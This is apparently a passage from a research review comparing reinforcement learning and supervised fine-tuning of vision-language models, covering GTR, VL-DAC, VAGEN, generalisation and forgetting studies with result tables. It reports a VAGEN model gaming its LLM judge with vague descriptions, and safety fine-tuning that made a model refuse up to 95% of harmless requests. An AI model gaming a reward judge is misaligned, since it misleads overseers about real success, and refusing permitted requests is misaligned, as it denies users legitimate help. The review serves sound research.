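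GTR reached 17.5% on Points24, compared with 2.5% for RL4VLM and 3.0% for the model before RL. Training on the corrected reasoning without RL reached 11.0%, so a little over half of the improvement came from supervision. GPT-4o, the teacher, scored 13.5% with the same program, so the smaller model outperformed it.

The corrections had to continue throughout training. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the corrections, the model's reasoning tended to collapse again. When they replaced the corrections with numerical scores from a VLM, the model collected more reward but did not solve more games.

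On ALFWorld, Zhai and colleagues gave the model a written description of each scene as well as an image. Wei and colleagues removed the description and added a list of previous actions. RL4VLM then scored 4%, below the 6% of the SFT model it started from, while GTR scored 17%. Much of RL4VLM's original 21.7% therefore probably depended on the text. MiniGPT-4, another VLM, reached 16% after SFT on expert examples alone, so RL was not clearly necessary for a score at this level.

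A stronger starting model makes the damage from RL easier to see. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Points24 comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model scored 22.0% after SFT and only 3.5% after RL4VLM training, whereas GTR raised it to 44.5%. All the RL methods in this comparison ended a game early once it became unsolvable. In the original GTR experiments, only GTR and the SFT-only version did so, which might have explained part of their advantage. In falling from 22.0% to 3.5%, the model got worse at the task it was practising, so this is not catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense.

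GTR is also expensive. Using GPT-4o as the teacher for 15,000 steps cost about $147 and took 86 hours. GTR-Turbo instead merges the weights of earlier versions of the model and uses the result as the teacher. The model earns extra reward when its reasoning stays close to what the merged version would write. GTR-Turbo reached 53.5% on Points24 and cut training time by about half. The teacher has no outside knowledge of the game, so the benefit probably comes largely from keeping the model's reasoning stable.

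### Later methods

Other researchers have focused on how PPO assigns credit. RL4VLM treats a whole response as one action, which is why it needs λ. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a central discussion in the field is whether to treat each token or each turn as one action.

*Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (Bredis, Dereka and colleagues, 2025) introduced VL-DAC, which removes λ by giving each token its own PPO ratio, while still estimating the expected reward only once per step. In a simple navigation task, RL4VLM with λ = 0.35 succeeded 98% of the time with Qwen2-VL-7B but only 55% with Google's Gemma3-4B. Raising λ to 0.5 brought Gemma up to 82% and Qwen down to 93%. VL-DAC reached 98% with Qwen and 93% with Gemma without tuning λ. This makes it more practical than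 RL4VLM, though RL4VLM worked just as well for Qwen with a well-chosen λ.

Bredis and colleagues also ran the test of general skills that was missing in 2024. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B separately in each of three simulators, then compared each trained model with the original on eight general image and video benchmarks scored out of 100. Every score changed by less than one point. RL on a narrow task therefore need not damage a VLM's other skills, but the experiment can't establish that RL was the reason, because they trained with LoRA and had no SFT model for comparison.

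In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained the reasoning directly, but with rewards instead of corrections. Their model describes what it sees and predicts what will happen after its action. A language model compares both statements with the true state of the environment and gives a reward for accuracy. The algorithm first works out how good each turn was, then distributes the credit among that turn's tokens. It also uses the whole history of a game, while RL4VLM trains on each step separately.

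Wang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including box-pushing puzzles, navigation and control of a simulated robot arm. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score rose from 0.21 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.75 without training on the tasks. RL without reasoning reached 0.28, and RL with free-form reasoning reached 0.67. Asking for descriptions and predictions raised the score to 0.76, and the additional rewards and credit assignment raised it to 0.82. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that gives every token in a turn the same credit, which they associate with RL4VLM. It reached 0.55 with the same response format.

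When its reasoning was rewarded, the model in some cases learned to write vague descriptions that satisfied the language model judging them, whatever was in the image. Its responses also became shorter and more uniform during training, with or without that reward. Because success rates rose at the same time, repetitive reasoning is not always a sign of thought collapse.

### Does the model learn to see better?

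Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, examined what changes inside a VLM during this kind of training. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task instead of estimating the expected reward. If every attempt earns the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal. *PIVOT* (2026) lists this among GRPO's main failures on five multi-turn benchmarks.

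GRPO raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on EZPoints from 1.56% to 81.25%, without an SFT stage first. The model also got better at answering simple questions about images from the game, such as which cards were showing. Across four environments, accuracy on such questions rose by up to about 11 points. SFT on 2,400 expert games per environment brought no improvement.

The researchers then trained small classifiers on the model's internal features. On EZPoints, classifiers using the vision encoder's features identified the cards almost perfectly before RL began. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the accuracy of classifiers using the encoder's features stayed between 21% and 24% throughout RL training, while the accuracy of those using a middle layer of the language model rose from 47.86% to 63.57%. So the language model seems to have become better at using visual information, with little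 change in the encoder.

The language model's attention to image tokens increased slightly during RL, which may be part of the reason. When the researchers increased this attention in the original model, without any training, they recovered some of the improvement on the image questions. They had searched for the size of increase that worked best, but the result still suggests that the original model was not using all the information its encoder had extracted from the images.

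## Does reinforcement learning keep and extend skills that supervised fine-tuning loses?

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning (RL) keeps and extends skills that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loses. But much of this advantage seems to come from the data, because RL trains a model on its own answers. SFT has matched or beaten RL when researchers chose the training examples carefully.

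People often conflate the claim that RL generalises better to new versions of a task with the claim that it preserves more of a model's unrelated skills. Chu and colleagues tested only the claim about generalisation.

### The 2025 comparison

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a VLM from Meta, with SFT. They then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal computation and training all the weights. They used two environments, each with a text-only version in which a written description replaces the picture.

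In GeneralPoints, as in Points24, the model makes 24 from four cards, but it writes the whole formula at once. The face cards all count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always states the rule. If the formula is wrong, a checking program returns an error message and the model tries again, with up to five attempts in total. A correct formula earns 5 points and a wrong one loses between 1 and 3.

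In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through street-view images of real cities. During training, it gives its turns as compass directions such as "northeast", while the test uses relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right".

The researchers kept the rules fixed to test how models handled changes in the images. They trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones, and trained models on routes in New York and tested them on routes around the world.

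| Test | Measure | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, new card values, text | Hands solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| GeneralPoints, new card values, images | Hands solved | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, new direction words, text | Correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, new direction words, images | Correct steps | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| GeneralPoints, red cards | Hands solved | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
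| V-IRL, new cities | Routes completed | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score, but some of RL's gains were small. With the new card values, the RL model still failed on about 85% of hands. Its gain also depended on retries. In a separate experiment on the text version, RL improved the score by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. In V-IRL with images and new direction words, neither the RL model nor the SFT model completed more than 1% of whole routes.

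The new-cities result, which looks more impressive, comes from a test with only 18 routes. The percentages correspond to 3 completed routes before the second stage, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. The RL gain is still large, but the SFT loss is a single route.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may also exaggerate how much the SFT model lost. A V-IRL episode ends after two failed attempts, and the paper's example routes begin with a turn. A model that keeps using compass words would fail at that turn and never reach the "forward" steps, which are the same under both rules.

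The SFT results on GeneralPoints with images are also hard to interpret, because SFT did not learn this version well even under the training rule. Chu and colleagues ran ten more experiments with different learning rates and trainable parts, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30% success. If the model never mastered the black cards, its low score on red cards is weak evidence of memorisation.

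They also found that RL made the model better at reading the cards, which they describe as a by-product of better generalisation. But their reward subtracted 1.5 points for misreading the cards, so RL was training card recognition directly.

### RL depends on its starting point

When the researchers applied RL to the original Llama model without any SFT, every run on the text version of GeneralPoints failed. The model wrote long, unstructured responses, so the checking program could not extract an answer to reward. They note that this result depends on the model, since DeepSeek had successfully trained a different one without SFT.

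Too much SFT was also a problem. Ma and colleagues applied RL to a V-IRL checkpoint after so much SFT that it got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new direction words. RL could not restore its performance, and the model kept following the training rule.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, started RL from many points during SFT on GeneralPoints. RL recovered performance on the changed rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Even then, it generally did not beat the best SFT checkpoint from earlier in training. So some of what looks like better generalisation may be RL repairing damage from SFT, and stopping SFT earlier might have avoided that damage.

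### Can SFT generalise as well?

Chu and colleagues tested whether poor SFT data could explain their results by adding failed attempts and error messages to the SFT examples for text GeneralPoints. Performance on the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data", but later experiments contradict this.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to the text version of GeneralPoints and first trained two language models on answers alone, always with the same rule in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then solved no hands under new rules. When they gave it a new rule but graded its answers by the old one, it scored 68%, close to its normal 71%. The model could still play the game, but it was ignoring the rule in the prompt, which had never changed during training.

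They then tried two changes to the examples. In some runs the prompts gave the face cards many different values, and in others the examples included written reasoning. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Face cards = 10 (usual training rule) | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT, answers with varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% |
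| SFT, reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| SFT, reasoning with varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% |

Training on varied prompts taught the model to follow the rule in the prompt, but it hardly helped when the rule also introduced numbers above 10. Chu and colleagues' test changes the rule and the numbers together, so a model can fail because it ignores the prompt or because it can't do the new arithmetic. Training on reasoning examples largely solved both problems in this game. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the model also needed varied prompts to follow renamed commands reliably.

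RL kept an advantage on one harder test. With five cards instead of four, Llama solved 37% of hands when trained with RL, against 23% with the best SFT recipe. The SFT recipe also depended on RL, because its reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had trained on the same game with RL. They show that SFT can pass on a skill that generalises once another model has learned it.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, worked with VLMs and did not need an RL-trained teacher. Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a question earns the same reward. RL therefore skips questions the model cannot yet answer, while SFT trains on them like any others.

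Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL answer each training question eight times and called a question hard if all eight answers were wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on only the hard ImageNet questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 7.08 points, but lowered it by 14.07 points on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings and other artistic styles. Training on medium-difficulty questions raised accuracy by a similar amount on ImageNet and by 1.35 points on ImageNet-R.

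They then compared RL with SFT on all the data and with SFT on the data without the hard questions. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets that differ from the training data, two for image classification and two for locating objects from a description.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.7% | 59.1% |
| SFT, all data | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| RL | 58.3% | 59.5% |
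| SFT, without hard questions | 59.4% | 62.1% |

RL beat ordinary SFT but hardly improved on the starting model, so here it mostly preserved an ability that SFT weakened. Removing the hard questions, which were only 13.5% of the ImageNet training data, let SFT overtake RL. It also slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.44% instead of 93.70%. Lu and colleagues used LoRA for most of their experiments and tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters.

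The amount of data matters too. In a typical comparison, SFT trains on one answer per question, while RL samples several. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than RL when trained on one correct answer per question, but matched it when trained on about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had sampled. About 98,000 of those answers were wrong, and including them helped, possibly because they contained some correct steps. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a larger model.

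Some of this transfer may come from answer format, as in the 2023 image-classification tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give. RL raised this to 45.7%, and SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question lowered it to 1.1%. The mathematics training probably changed how often the models gave an answer that the scoring program could read. It is unlikely to have taught the RL model so much general knowledge or erased so much from the SFT model.

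*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) concludes, much as Hou and colleagues do, that generalisation depends on the data, the optimisation and the model's ability as well as on the training objective. There is now fairly strong evidence that SFT does not necessarily make models memorise. The evidence that it can replace RL is weaker, because both Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues got their best results with answers from RL-trained models.

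### Does RL forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the other claim. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then measured its old skills on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and programming. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, which controls a robot arm from images and instructions, to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

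A method can seem to forget less because it has learned less. To account for this, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and the old ones. Old skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

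The lowest SFT learning rate in the language-model experiments was 1e-5, ten times the rate at which Li and colleagues found almost no forgetting in a VLM. A lower rate might therefore have narrowed the gap between SFT and RL. But the learning rate can't fully explain the gap, because RL caused little forgetting at rates between 1e-5 and 5e-5.

Forgetting followed how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a question x, it is

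KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)],

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y | x) is the fine-tuned model's probability for the same answer. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It becomes large if the fine-tuned model has almost ruled out answers that the original often gave. The researchers averaged it over questions from the new task, so they needed no data from the old ones.

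Their most thorough test of the link between KL divergence and forgetting used a small network that they could run hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify clothing images and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so there were many equally good solutions. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whether it had trained with SFT or RL. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

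RL may stay closer to the original model than SFT because it trains on answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. RL samples from these answers and rewards both correct ones. If it removes the wrong answers without changing the balance between the correct ones, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. An SFT dataset might contain only the second answer, and training on it would push that answer's probability from 0.1 towards 1, a much larger change for the same accuracy.

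Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct solution closest to the original model. The proof uses KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting nearly as well in the small network (R² = 0.93). The assumptions do not generally hold for neural networks, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee that RL will preserve old skills.

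RL forgot less because it trained on answers sampled from the model itself, not because it also learned from wrong answers, which ordinary SFT never sees. On the science questions, a version of RL that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full RL. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like SFT.

For the digit task, the researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did.

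SFT on the science questions damaged old skills about as much at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, whereas in the PaLM-E results larger models forgot much less. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the KL relationship holds in the largest models, or why moving further from the original model on a new task should damage old skills.

### Forgetting in VLMs depends on who wrote the examples

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, ran a similar comparison on VLMs. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the correct order. The original model solved none of these puzzles. They trained it with RL and with three kinds of SFT example: answers alone, answers with reasoning by GPT-4o, and correct responses from the RL-trained model. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version:

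| Training | Jigsaw puzzles | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Reading documents (DocVQA) | College-level questions (MMMU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| RL | 75% | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT, answers only | 80% | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's responses | 81% | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

RL preserved the old skills best, but it took 27,360 training steps, compared with 400 for SFT on answers alone. It also used a tenth of the SFT learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the original model, so we cannot attribute the whole gap in retention to RL itself.

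The three SFT runs used the same learning rate and batch size, which makes the effect of the examples clearer. Training on the RL-trained model's responses instead of GPT-4o's reasoning raised the RefCOCO score from 52.5 to 81.4 and slightly improved results on the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model already gave the RL-trained model's wording a fairly high probability, and GPT-4o's wording a lower one. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account, since training on more probable text should change the model less.

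In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped RL while the model's accuracy on the puzzles was still below 5%, collected its reasoning and attached the correct answers. SFT on these examples taught the puzzles about as well as the other methods and preserved old skills much better than SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning did. Familiar wording seems to have mattered more for retention than sound reasoning.

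Some of the loss was again superficial. After SFT on answers alone, the model often responded to RefCOCO questions with a bare list of numbers, as in the jigsaw task, instead of a labelled box around the object. Its score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, fell from 62.8 to 0.0, well below the score expected from guessing. Shenfeld and colleagues found signs of a deeper change in their language model. They compared how it represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities among the paragraphs was unchanged. The result was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, although both models had reached similar accuracy on the new task.

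### Safe behaviour

Zhai and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers look for unsafe outputs. A direct test of safe behaviour would be to fine-tune a VLM on harmless data and compare its refusals of harmful requests before and after. If refusals follow the same KL relationship as other skills, RL should weaken them less than SFT, but Shenfeld, Zhang and their colleagues do not report a test that would show this.

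Fine-tuning on safety examples can cause the opposite problem, making models refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such training made VLMs refuse more harmful requests, both when answering questions about images and when locating objects in them, but also somewhat more harmless ones. It cites a far larger increase in harmless refusals found by Rong and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking separately on two safety datasets. The original model refused 21.0% of the harmless requests in the MOSSBench test, compared with 95.0% after training on VLGuard and 64.0% after training on Think-in-Safety. A test of safe behaviour after fine-tuning therefore has to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.
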